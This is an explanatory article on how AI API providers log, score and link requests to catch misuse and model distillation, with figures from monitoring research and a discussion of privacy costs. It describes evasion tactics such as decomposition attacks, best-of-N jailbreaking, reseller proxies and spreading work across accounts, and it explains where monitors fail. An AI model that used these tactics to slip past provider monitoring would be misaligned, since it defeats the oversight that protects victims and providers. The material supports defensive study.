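# Usage monitoring at AI model APIs: detecting misuse and extraction, and what it costs in privacy

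## What do model providers record about API use, and what are they looking for?

Model providers, the companies that run AI models and sell access to them, monitor usage by recording and analysing what customers send, what the models answer and which accounts are involved, in order to find prohibited uses. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are two of the largest providers. Most people use these models in a chat window, but businesses and software developers usually use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests and receive answers. There are far too many requests for employees to watch as they arrive, so providers rely on software that reads the records. Those records include source code, medical notes and contracts, mostly from people who have done nothing wrong. A provider that keeps more records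 and connects them better is more likely to spot an abuser, but it also learns more about everyone else.

### A request and its traces

Suppose a travel company runs a booking assistant. When a traveller types a question, the company's software combines it with standing instructions for the model (the system prompt), the earlier turns of the conversation and perhaps an uploaded itinerary. The software sends all of this to the provider with an API key, a secret string that identifies the company's account. The provider's servers check the key, run the model on the text and send back the answer, often a few words at a time (streaming).

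An exchange with the API leaves behind content and metadata. Content is the text and files sent to the model and the output it returns. Even one request can contain a lot of content, because the model retains no information between calls and the software often resends the whole conversation at every turn. Metadata is everything else, including the time, the network address, the volume of text, and the payment method on the account.

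OpenAI makes roughly this distinction between customer content and "system data", which covers account details, usage statistics, billing and support requests. But the distinction is not always clear. OpenAI's system data includes the "structured output schema", a template in which the customer lists the fields it wants in an answer, and a template with a field for HIV status reveals a lot even when the field is empty. The score that an automated check assigns to a prompt is also a borderline case, which OpenAI treats as metadata derived from content.

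By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of almost all API use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the scores. OpenAI separately stores some data, such as saved conversations, to make features work. Since March 2023, it has not trained its models on API data unless the customer opts in.

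Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI offers it only to customers it has approved, and its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. ZDR applies to content, so OpenAI still keeps the administrative records in its *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*, such as changes to users and keys.

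### Misuse and extraction

The first target of monitoring is misuse, which means using a model for harmful work that the provider's rules forbid. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, sorts its cases into cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the copying of models. In one case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for a rocket, test-fired it, and came back within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. In another, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 Claude-driven personas talked with at least 25,000 people, who had signed up for a service advertised as fully human.

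Providers look for misuse to protect its victims. Anthropic adds that a provider may see weapons engineering while it is still going on, whereas governments and United Nations panels have historically pieced weapons programmes together from recovered hardware. Providers also have a duty to their own customers. In one case, an extortion group stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

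It is unclear how common misuse is. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic says its own cases are the most notable and novel ones and are not typical. Such counts include only what investigators found and chose to write up, so they are a poor guide to the share of users who do harm.

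The second target is extraction, which means copying a model's abilities, or in some attacks its internal numerical values, through the API without permission. The usual method is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but providers object when a competitor does it covertly and at scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

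Anthropic argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that copying undermines American export controls on chips. It also points out that copying is faster and far cheaper for competitors than developing the same capabilities themselves. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each reason matters to Anthropic. The figures and attributions come from Anthropic, which has a grievance, but that does not make them wrong.

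Misuse and extraction call for rather different searches. A phishing email or a piece of malware is harmful in itself, so a provider can look for it by checking single answers. In extraction, each answer is usually a working program or a well-argued solution, exactly what an honest customer pays for, and the harm comes from collecting them. Prompts that try to make a model write out its hidden reasoning are a partial exception. That reasoning is valuable training material, and Anthropic has built detectors for such prompts.

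### From log to ban

To monitor API use, a provider normally logs a request, scores it, links it with others, has a machine or a person review what looks bad, and acts on the findings.

Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes how the company monitors use of the OpenAI models it sells through Azure, its cloud service. An automated classifier first rates prompts and answers by type and severity of harm. A second system then examines the customer's overall record, looking at how often the classifier has found harmful content, how severe it was, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts, meaning prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, count as a sign of intent. Providers can also link separate accounts if shared payment details or synchronised traffic suggest that one actor is running them.

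By default, Microsoft then has another AI model review a sample of the flagged material. Employees review it when the model's confidence is too low or automated review is unavailable, and they need a manager's approval to open the data. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

OpenAI applies sanctions in finer steps. *Safety checks* describes a process introduced with GPT-5 and currently aimed mainly at risky biology and chemistry. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. For a suspicious individual user, OpenAI may first hold back the streamed answer while it runs extra checks. When it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks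 the user, which it cannot currently undo. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the loss of access is temporary and the customer can appeal. OpenAI says there that its systems are still being calibrated and may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

The last steps in the chain are bans and reports to others. Anthropic can demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of operating from countries it does not serve, and it bans those that fail to provide it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators use the findings from a finished case to build better classifiers and, where relevant, share those findings with governments and other partners. Flagged traffic from one customer can therefore change how the provider scores all other customers' traffic.

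A provider can also screen prompts before deciding whether to log them. For its ordinary models, Google Cloud runs classifiers first and may log a customer's prompts only once the classifiers detect suspicious activity, so it stores no prompts from most customers for this purpose. An investigator who opens a case presumably has little to review from before the first flag.

### Single requests and patterns

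Providers can check each request alone (per-request detection) or several requests, sessions or accounts together (cross-request detection). Per-request detection can stop an answer before the customer sees it, and it works without keeping any content afterwards.

Anthropic describes a case in which a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used a model while routing European-made goods through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Each request seemed "individually mundane", according to Anthropic. The requests were the kind a purchasing clerk might make, such as finding suppliers of magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), writing a polite email in English and Chinese to request a quotation, drafting a tender document, and calculating the markup at each stage of an import.

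However, a per-request check for sanctions evasion might have caught the briefings that the manager also had Claude write, because they openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. A more careful buyer would have written them without Claude.

Some direct evidence shows that splitting up work helps an abuser. In an Iranian malware case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the user broke the job into fragments and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Repetition is also impossible to detect from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through. One odd prompt is weak evidence of misuse, but hundreds of near-copies are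 hard to explain innocently unless the sender is a researcher testing the model.

To find patterns across requests, a provider must keep some record of them, which complicates zero data retention. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default required 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its strongest models. In August, OpenAI previewed a system meant to find patterns without giving its staff access to the content. The record doesn't have to include the text, however. Anthropic relied heavily on network addresses and other request metadata when it attributed the distillation campaigns to particular companies. OpenAI applies its thresholds for suspicious cyber activity to zero-retention customers too, which implies that it keeps some count of flags for longer than it keeps the requests that triggered them.

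### Four routes to the same model

What a provider can see also depends on how the request arrives. With a direct account, the simplest route, the model's developer receives the content, knows which API key was used, and holds the payment and network details.

When the customer is an app, the model provider receives the content but knows only the app's account. It cannot identify the traveller using the booking assistant unless the travel company passes something on. OpenAI lets apps attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code for each end user, and advises them to scramble the email address or internal ID behind it to avoid sending personal information. Gateways that pass requests on to several companies' models can also carry the code, as Vercel's *Safety identifiers* describes. OpenAI recommends the identifier but does not require it. If an app omits it, OpenAI may suspend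 the whole organisation for suspicious cyber activity because it cannot single out the user responsible.

Even the full text of prompts and responses may not show what an app is for. In the dating-app case, the system prompt read like that of an ordinary companion or roleplay service, and no exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money.

On a cloud platform, the customer's contract is with Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and the cloud company does much or all of the monitoring. Microsoft states that prompts to OpenAI's models on Azure, and the models' answers, are not available to OpenAI. Amazon Web Services (AWS) states in *Data retention* that any content it retains from Bedrock, its model-hosting service, stays with AWS and does not go to the model's developer. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps the traffic that a classifier has flagged, writes to the customer and may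 suspend access, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic handles the retained data itself on "Claude Platform on AWS", which is a separate offering from Bedrock.

Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for the outside models it designates "Advanced AI". It says that both Google and the model's developer run automated tools on the logs, and it requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to enable sharing of this data with Anthropic. Anthropic says that data retained when customers use the model through Google Cloud stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's tools analyse the logs there, but neither company explicitly says that they do.

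These arrangements keep customers' content away from one more company, which many customers will want. But if someone splits a project between a direct Claude account and Bedrock, Anthropic holds part of the evidence and AWS holds the rest. Anthropic reports that the networks behind the distillation campaigns spread their traffic across its own API and third-party clouds.

The last route is through resellers. Some are legitimate businesses. Others, often called proxy services, open accounts under false identities or use stolen keys, and sell access to people whom the developer does not serve. The developer sees the full content but attributes it to the wrong person. Anthropic investigated one account over a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens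 of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In such a case, a pattern across requests may not reflect any one person's activity, and a ban affects every customer behind the account.

Some people use this route without knowing it. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, while those customers believed they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. One customer, an engineer building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned enterprise, sent requests that contained live credentials from several major companies.

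## How is harmful use detected when it is spread over many requests and accounts?

Someone applying for remote jobs under a false identity might ask a language model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, just as honest applicants do. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) uses this kind of fraud to show why checking single prompts is not enough. The provider has to keep some information from one request to the next. It might keep the whole text, a score, a summary or a list of what the customer has obtained so far, for one conversation, one account or all accounts together. Researchers have tested most of these options since 2025, almost always on simulated users.

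### Reading a conversation as it grows

A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless on their own. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting these attacks with a sequential monitor, an AI model that rereads the conversation each time a message arrives and rates how suspicious it has become. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reuses the tasks and monitor prompts from that paper in a broader test.

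The researchers tested the monitors on 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless sequences for comparison. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, acted as the assistant and simulated the output of any tools it used. The monitors went through each transcript in order and gave scores from 1 to 10. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that at most 10% of the harmless transcripts triggered it. When Gemma 4 was also the monitor, it flagged 78.4% of the harmful transcripts if it saw only the assistant's current message and 95.6% if it saw the whole conversation.

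In those figures, a flag anywhere in the transcript counts as a catch. Pramod and colleagues also marked the stretch between the assistant's first harmful step and the completion of the task, and checked whether the first flag fell inside it. The whole-conversation monitor's first flag did so in only 16.6% of harmful transcripts. Nearly all the others came too early, often on the user's message just before the assistant did anything wrong. When the researchers told the monitor to judge only the assistant's latest action, with the rest of the conversation as background, the share rose to 43.3% and the overall catch rate hardly fell. The best result, 49.5%, came from using two models, one to copy out the relevant passages and the other to score only those passages.

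A flag raised one message early does little damage if it only moves the account up a review queue. If it blocks the customer, however, the provider is acting before the evidence exists.

The results on refusals are harder to excuse. The researchers copied the harmful transcripts but changed them so that the assistant refused at the first harmful step and no harm was done. Monitors that judged the assistant's actions still flagged 28–48% of these copies on most of the models tested. A provider that counts such flags as completed misuse will overstate how much harm its model is doing, though it arguably should still want to know about refused requests, since they are evidence about the customer.

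The timing figures somewhat overstate performance because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for testing. Choosing them on separate data lowered Gemma's timing scores on split tasks by about 12 percentage points on average. This kind of sequential monitor also starts over whenever the customer opens a new conversation.

### Keeping a record for each account

To remember a customer between conversations, the provider can keep a running total. Suppose a classifier gives request number t a score s(t) between 0 and 1. The account's total is then

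S(t) = λ × S(t − 1) + s(t),

where λ is a number slightly below 1 that lets old suspicion fade. When S(t) passes a threshold, the provider reviews the account. The method is cheap, and the provider can delete the text of each request once it has the score. Microsoft's second-stage check, which looks at how often and how severely a customer's traffic has set off the classifier, works on similar information. OpenAI also takes severity and repeat behaviour into account when it enforces its rules, as SC Media reported.

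Adding up prompt scores can make a heavy but ordinary user look worse than someone who sends a few high-scoring prompts. If scores don't fade over time, 200 ordinary prompts that score 0.02 each total 4.0, while four prompts that score 0.9 each total 3.6. Averaging corrects for volume but can hide a few bad prompts among many ordinary ones. Four prompts that score 0.9 each, mixed with 196 ordinary ones, bring the average only to about 0.04.

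In a design by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, a small classifier scores how harmful each of a user's prompts seems, and the system stores the 30 highest-scoring prompts, however old they are. When a new prompt arrives, a second model reads the stored prompts together and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful.

To test it, the researchers needed questions that safe models refuse and weak models cannot answer. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite items from WMDP, a public question set about hazardous knowledge, into more dangerous ones, then filtered the results down to 50 biology questions, about 1% of those generated. Pieces of these questions represented harmful use, while pieces of the original WMDP questions, which leading models answer freely, represented legitimate use. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless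 one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 on single pieces, and 0.76 after the researchers trained it on examples from the same source. They then simulated users with 10 to 400 past prompts. Giving the trained Llama Guard the stored prompts raised its score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but the score of Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The stored prompts evidently help most when the model is good at connecting the pieces.

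The test was harder than monitoring real traffic in that the detector had to tell dangerous biology from closely related biology, rather than from everyday requests such as recipes. But it was also easier, because harmful users were much more common in the test than they are in real traffic. False positives still rose sharply for every classifier that Brown and colleagues tried when harmful prompts made up only a small part of a user's history.

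#### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic has used a different kind of record to monitor real customers. In October 2024 it released "computer use", which lets Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A request for the same click may come from someone testing a website or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes the system Anthropic built to tell them apart.

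An interaction may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (pieces of words) and many screenshots, so a model first summarises each one in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and details such as the language. Hundreds of summaries, usually all from one user, then fit into a single prompt, and a model writes a report on that user's overall activity. The report places any harmful behaviour in one of several tiers and cites the interactions that support its conclusions. Finally, an employee reads the reports the system marks as serious. If the employee agrees that something looks wrong, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others before Anthropic warns or bans the user.

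The random sample is a sensible precaution, because the model picked the cited interactions to support its own conclusion. Anthropic's staff also compared individual summaries with the originals, and rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm from. These ratings show that the summaries are faithful, but the post gives no figure for the share of abusers the system finds.

A summary can also reveal harms that nobody had listed. Sumers and colleagues report that the system flagged attempts to buy precursors and components for explosives, which its instructions did not specifically mention. Excluding activity by people hired to test the safeguards, the worst misuse they found was some advertising spam on online marketplaces. Anthropic restricts access to the summaries as tightly as access to the original text, which is sensible because a page describing everything a person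 has done with a model is easier to misuse than the raw logs. A separate Anthropic system, Clio, groups conversations from many users to study broad patterns.

#### An inventory of parts

A provider can also track what a customer has obtained, whatever purpose the customer states. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, argue that a working piece of code is firmer evidence than a stated purpose, which is easy to fake. For their detector, experts first break each kind of attack into parts. After every session, a model checks only the assistant's output and marks each part as present (1) or absent (0). The detector then combines the sessions, so a part that has appeared once stays marked. If an attack has three parts and two sessions give (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the user's inventory is (1, 0, 1), or two parts out of three. The provider sets the fraction that triggers a flag.

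Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 simulated histories that combined attacks, failed attack attempts and public ChatGPT conversations. All three detectors used the same model.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages together | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet's inventory of parts | 75.0% | about 95% |

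(The last figure is derived from the combined score of 84.0% that Isak and Dressman report for Magnet.) Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions, and which of the two methods was used mattered much less. The inventory held up better against repetition, though. When the researchers added 25 copies of one session to a history, the detector based on 20 messages caught 43% of attacks and Magnet caught 66%.

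An inventory needs very little storage, and a provider could in principle delete the conversations and keep only the ones and zeros. However, it can find only attacks that experts have already broken down into parts, and the experiment covered just two of those. Its entries also never expire, so a web developer who builds a login page, an email template and a hosting script over a year of ordinary work could match several items in a phishing inventory. Adding harmless conversations had little effect on the experiment's results, but random chats are an easier test than the history of a professional whose daily work resembles the attack.

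### Searching across accounts

The methods described so far assume that the provider knows which requests come from the same user. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works without this information by looking for related requests across accounts.

The monitor scores how suspicious each new request is on its own. It then turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares this embedding with the centres of existing clusters and adds the request to the closest one, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. It keeps the most suspicious requests in each cluster and discards duplicates. If the new request is suspicious on its own, or if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a set limit, a second model reads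 the request alongside the suspicious ones from other accounts and decides whether to refuse it.

Clusters save time because there are far fewer of them than conversations. Comparing each request with every earlier one would be far too slow for a service with millions of conversations. Only rare cases go to the second model, so about 99% of requests took little longer than under a standard monitor.

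The researchers had an AI model split exercises from cybersecurity competitions into small tasks and give them to other models, none of which knew the overall goal. They hid these conversations among harmless ones, mostly from coding assistants. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of the campaigns while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor with the same rate of wrong refusals caught 55%. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87%, depending on its settings, and the standard monitor caught 75% with a similar rate of wrong refusals. The new monitor also detected campaigns about 30% earlier.

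This gain is modest, and it shrinks as harmless traffic grows. In one of the researchers' examples, with 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, an error rate of 1.47% would mean about 400 wrongly refused conversations. Harmful use is presumably much rarer than one in a hundred on a real service. The researchers also counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, but a single refusal might only slow a persistent attacker down.

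Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor from 1,159 user IDs, knowing exactly how it worked. The researchers were surprised to find that the monitor was also useful against ordinary jailbreaks, because people who find a promising trick tend to try variations of it from several accounts. The monitor flagged more activity as related activity built up in other sessions, but the length of a conversation made little difference after the first few thousand tokens. This is fairly direct evidence that the other sessions contained information the current one lacked. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that someone who puts enough effort into disguising a task can still get part of it done.

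The monitor groups texts without establishing who wrote them, so requests from two students solving the same security exercise could end up in the same cluster. One student might then get a refusal partly because of what the other had asked.

OpenAI uses a similar escalation from light checks to more intensive ones on the agents its own staff run. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages as activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal values), a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. The post treats outside use of Astra, the company's strongest model family, separately, so customers' traffic may not go through the same stages. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, covers the family's critical capabilities and safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published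 that November, says OpenAI's protections in outside use aim to guard against misuse by customers and against misalignment, meaning unwanted behaviour by the model itself.

### Working out who is behind the accounts

To make a ban last, a provider has to identify the person behind the account, which it doesn't need to do to refuse a request. OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts as well as the one that broke the rules, and may try to stop the user from opening new ones, according to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a digest of an OpenAI post. To do this, the company has to infer which accounts belong to the same user.

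A shared payment card is good evidence that accounts are linked, because few strangers share one. A shared network range is weaker evidence, since a university or mobile carrier can put thousands of people behind the same addresses. Timing can also link accounts if they repeatedly start and stop together, and synchronised traffic was one of the signs in the distillation campaigns. Similar prompts are evidence if they match more closely than two people's prompts would by chance. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes near-duplicates of refused requests as a strong sign that someone is trying to get around a model's safeguards. If the near-duplicates come from different accounts, they may also have the same author.

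Bayes' rule gives a way to add up such evidence. Each signal has a likelihood ratio, which is how often the signal appears when two accounts have the same operator, divided by how often it appears when they don't. If half of all same-operator pairs share a card and only one in 1,000 unrelated pairs does, the ratio for a shared card is 500. Suppose that the ratio is 10 for a shared network range and 50 for near-identical prompts, and that before looking at any of this the investigator puts the odds of a common operator at 1 to 10,000. (All of these numbers are made up for the example.) Then

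odds = 1/10,000 × 500 × 10 × 50 = 25.

Odds of 25 to 1 correspond to a probability of 25/26, or about 96%. The card alone raises the probability to only about 5%. Adding the network range raises it to 33%, and adding the prompts raises it to about 96%.

But multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent, in the sense that a match on one makes a match on another no more likely once we know whether the operator is the same. Now suppose that two strangers buy access from the same reseller. The reseller pays for both accounts with its own card, sends all the traffic through its own servers and puts the same standing instructions in front of every prompt. Given that the card matches for this reason, the network range and the prompts will match too, and they would do so for strangers about as often as for a single person. Their ratios drop from 10 and 50 to roughly 1, and

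odds = 1/10,000 × 500 × 1 × 1 = 1/20.

The probability is now about 5%. The investigator sees the same three matches as before, and only the explanation for them has changed. If the customers wrote their prompts without any text from the reseller and the prompts still matched, the factor of 50 would still apply and the probability would be about 71%. But if resale is so common that one in 100 unrelated pairs shares a card, the ratio for the card drops to 50 and the probability to about 0.5%.

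The starting odds matter just as much. A service with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs of accounts. Even if every account had exactly one sibling, only one pair in a million would share an operator. A pair that matched on the same three signals would then have only a 20% chance of sharing an operator, even if the signals were fully independent. Starting from a few accounts already under suspicion is much safer than searching the whole customer base for matches. A provider can also check how often all three signals occur together in accounts it knows are unrelated, so that it doesn't have to assume the signals are independent.

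None of the experiments described above tested links based on payment or network data. Isak and Dressman leave such links to future work. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues assume a stable identifier for each user. They defend this by arguing that every new account takes effort and perhaps another payment method, that switching between accounts can itself look abnormal, and that providers could one day use the identity checks banks already make. These points are reasonable, but they don't establish how often a provider links the wrong people, and outsiders have no data to find out.

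### Genuine accounts in the wrong hands

Account linking is of little use when someone steals a customer's API key, because the name, payment card and account history all belong to the victim.

The provider can compare an account's current use with its past use. Suppose the travel company's booking assistant usually sends short questions about flights and hotels from the same few servers, mostly in the daytime. One night, someone uses the company's key from an unfamiliar network, without the usual system prompt, to ask about breaking into servers. Any one of these changes could be innocent, since the company might have moved to a new host or launched a new product. All of them at once are much harder to explain, although here too the signals are not independent, because a new product often brings a new host and a new system prompt.

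*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends a similar check within a session, where a sudden move from routine questions to running code or trying to access sensitive data may mean someone is abusing the access. The comparison works best for accounts that normally send only a few kinds of request. A general coding platform normally sends almost every kind of technical request, so a thief's requests may not stand out.

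Stolen keys also distort a provider's account records. If the provider averages scores over time, a customer's long, clean history can hide the thief's misuse. That misuse also remains on the customer's record afterwards. The right response to a theft is to cancel the key and warn the customer, so the provider needs to recognise the theft before deciding whether to ban the account.

### Two investigations

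In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets around the world. A separate program, called an orchestrator, split the operation into small jobs and presented them to Claude as defensive security work. A job might be to map a system or check whether credentials were valid. According to the summary by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, Anthropic recognised the campaign later by combining evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues add that Anthropic identified and banned the accounts involved as part of its response.

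The orchestrator was outside Claude, so the overall plan didn't have to appear in any conversation that Anthropic could read, and investigators had to reconstruct it from the jobs. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that Anthropic's report does not specify how the attackers spread the work over different identities, so it is much less clear how investigators linked the accounts.

That gap limits what one can learn from the case. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues take it as support for keeping a record on each user, since Anthropic was able to act against accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, present it as an example of why monitors must look across accounts. A good record on each account might have been enough if most of the work went through a few of them, but it would not have been if the attackers spread the work thinly over many, and only Anthropic can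 say which they did.

Influence operations are a different problem because most of the evidence is on public websites and social media. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* in The Record, a cybersecurity news site. OpenAI said the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators wrote under seven invented journalists' names and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

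A provider's logs can show someone drafting an article or an official-looking document, but not who employs the writer, whether the staff understand the purpose of their work, or whether anyone reads the result. To find that out, an investigator has to match the logs with public material. An invented byline is especially useful for this because it can appear both in the prompts and on the published article, and a reseller's customers are unlikely to share one by accident.

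In an October 2025 threat report, OpenAI described its general approach as looking at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". The report acknowledged that translating a text, modifying code or building a website can be innocent or abusive depending on the context. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* noted at the time that the company does not explain in detail how it flags possible abuse. Companies have a fair reason to withhold these details, since a full explanation would help the people they are trying to catch. Without one, journalists and researchers can examine the fake articles and the front organisation, but have to take OpenAI's word for which accounts produced them.

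## How is the copying of a model told apart from ordinary heavy use?

A company that marks school essays might send a provider the same instructions 50,000 times in one night, with a different essay attached each time. A rival developer collecting training data might send traffic that looks much the same. Both pay their bills, and neither asks for anything harmful. They differ in what they do with the answers, which the provider can't see, so it has to infer their purpose from the pattern of requests and from who seems to be sending them.

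### Early attacks and an early alarm

Extraction is older than chatbots. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that customers could copy some models exactly just by using them. One of their targets was logistic regression, a simple model that turns a few numbers about, say, a loan applicant into a probability p. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, it works like this:

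log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

The model consists only of the numbers w₁, w₂ and b. If the API returns p, querying (0, 0) reveals b, (1, 0) reveals w₁ + b, and (0, 1) reveals w₂ + b. These three queries are enough to copy the model perfectly, and no monitor could pick them out of a customer's traffic.

Copying a neural network takes many queries, which a provider can examine for signs of copying. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) measured how far each of a client's queries was from the client's earlier ones. For honest users of an image classifier, these distances roughly followed a bell curve. Attackers at the time made many of their queries by altering earlier ones in small steps, which distorted the curve. PRADA raised an alarm when the distances departed too far from a bell curve.

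PRADA works poorly for language models because it relies on attackers sending artificial inputs, and someone copying a language model doesn't need them. Exam questions, encyclopaedia passages and programming tasks are natural text that also makes good training material. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) adapted PRADA to text and tested it on batches of 1,500 queries. The adapted version wrongly flagged 7.3% of harmless batches. It caught 77.8% of batches made up entirely of extraction queries, but only 18.9% of batches in which extraction queries made up 5%.

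Their own detector compares a whole batch with past traffic that the provider believes to be harmless. It turns each query into an embedding and calculates

difference = (average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, the terms nearly cancel. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing harmless batches with one another, so it doesn't need examples of attacks. This detector flagged 0.3% of harmless batches and every batch of pure extraction traffic. It caught 93.7% of batches in which 10% of the queries came from an attacker, and 59% of batches in which 5% did.

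These are good results, but each test compared one kind of extraction with one fairly narrow kind of normal use, such as film reviews or questions about medicine. Normal traffic on a general-purpose API is much more varied. The detector also measures only whether traffic is unusual, so a new customer with an unusual business could trigger it.

Some attacks still target a model's internal values. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited the model's last step, which multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a large matrix to get a score for every token the model might write next. There are many more tokens than h, so every score list is a combination of the same h patterns. An attacker who reconstructs enough score lists can count the patterns to find h, and can work out the matrix up to a change of coordinates. The researchers recovered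 this matrix from some of OpenAI's older models, and OpenAI and Google then restricted the API features that the attack relied on. Providers can't prevent distillation this way, because it uses only the ordinary answers that every customer pays for.

### Signs of distillation

Teaching a student model an ability takes a great many examples of it. Anthropic therefore lists three hallmarks of distillation: heavy volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is obviously valuable for training.

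Some requests are suspicious because of the output they seek. One campaign asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step, which produces worked solutions for a student model to imitate. Other requests had Claude grade answers against a rubric. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A developer that uses Claude as the grader copies its judgement rather than its prose. In the provider's log, these grading requests look much like requests to mark essays.

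Anthropic gives the example of a prompt, harmless on its own, to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights grounded in real data, with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any company selling business reports could use that as its system prompt, so one copy is almost no evidence of distillation. Thousands of copies aren't much stronger evidence, because a product sends its system prompt with every request. In Anthropic's example, variations of the prompt also arrive through hundreds of coordinated accounts, which is stronger evidence because an honest company rarely needs such accounts.

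Coordination can show up in timing alone. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, looks only at when each request arrives and when its answer ends. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for one answer before sending its next request on another account. About eight accounts are busy at any moment, and the total hardly changes. Khilar measures this with the ratio

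R = (variance of the total number of requests in progress) / (sum of the variances for the separate accounts).

An account that is busy a fifth of the time has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the variances of 40 such accounts add up to 6.4. If the accounts belong to 40 unrelated people, the number busy at once also has a variance of about 6.4, and R is about 1. If exactly eight of the 40 are busy at every moment, that number has no variance and R is 0.

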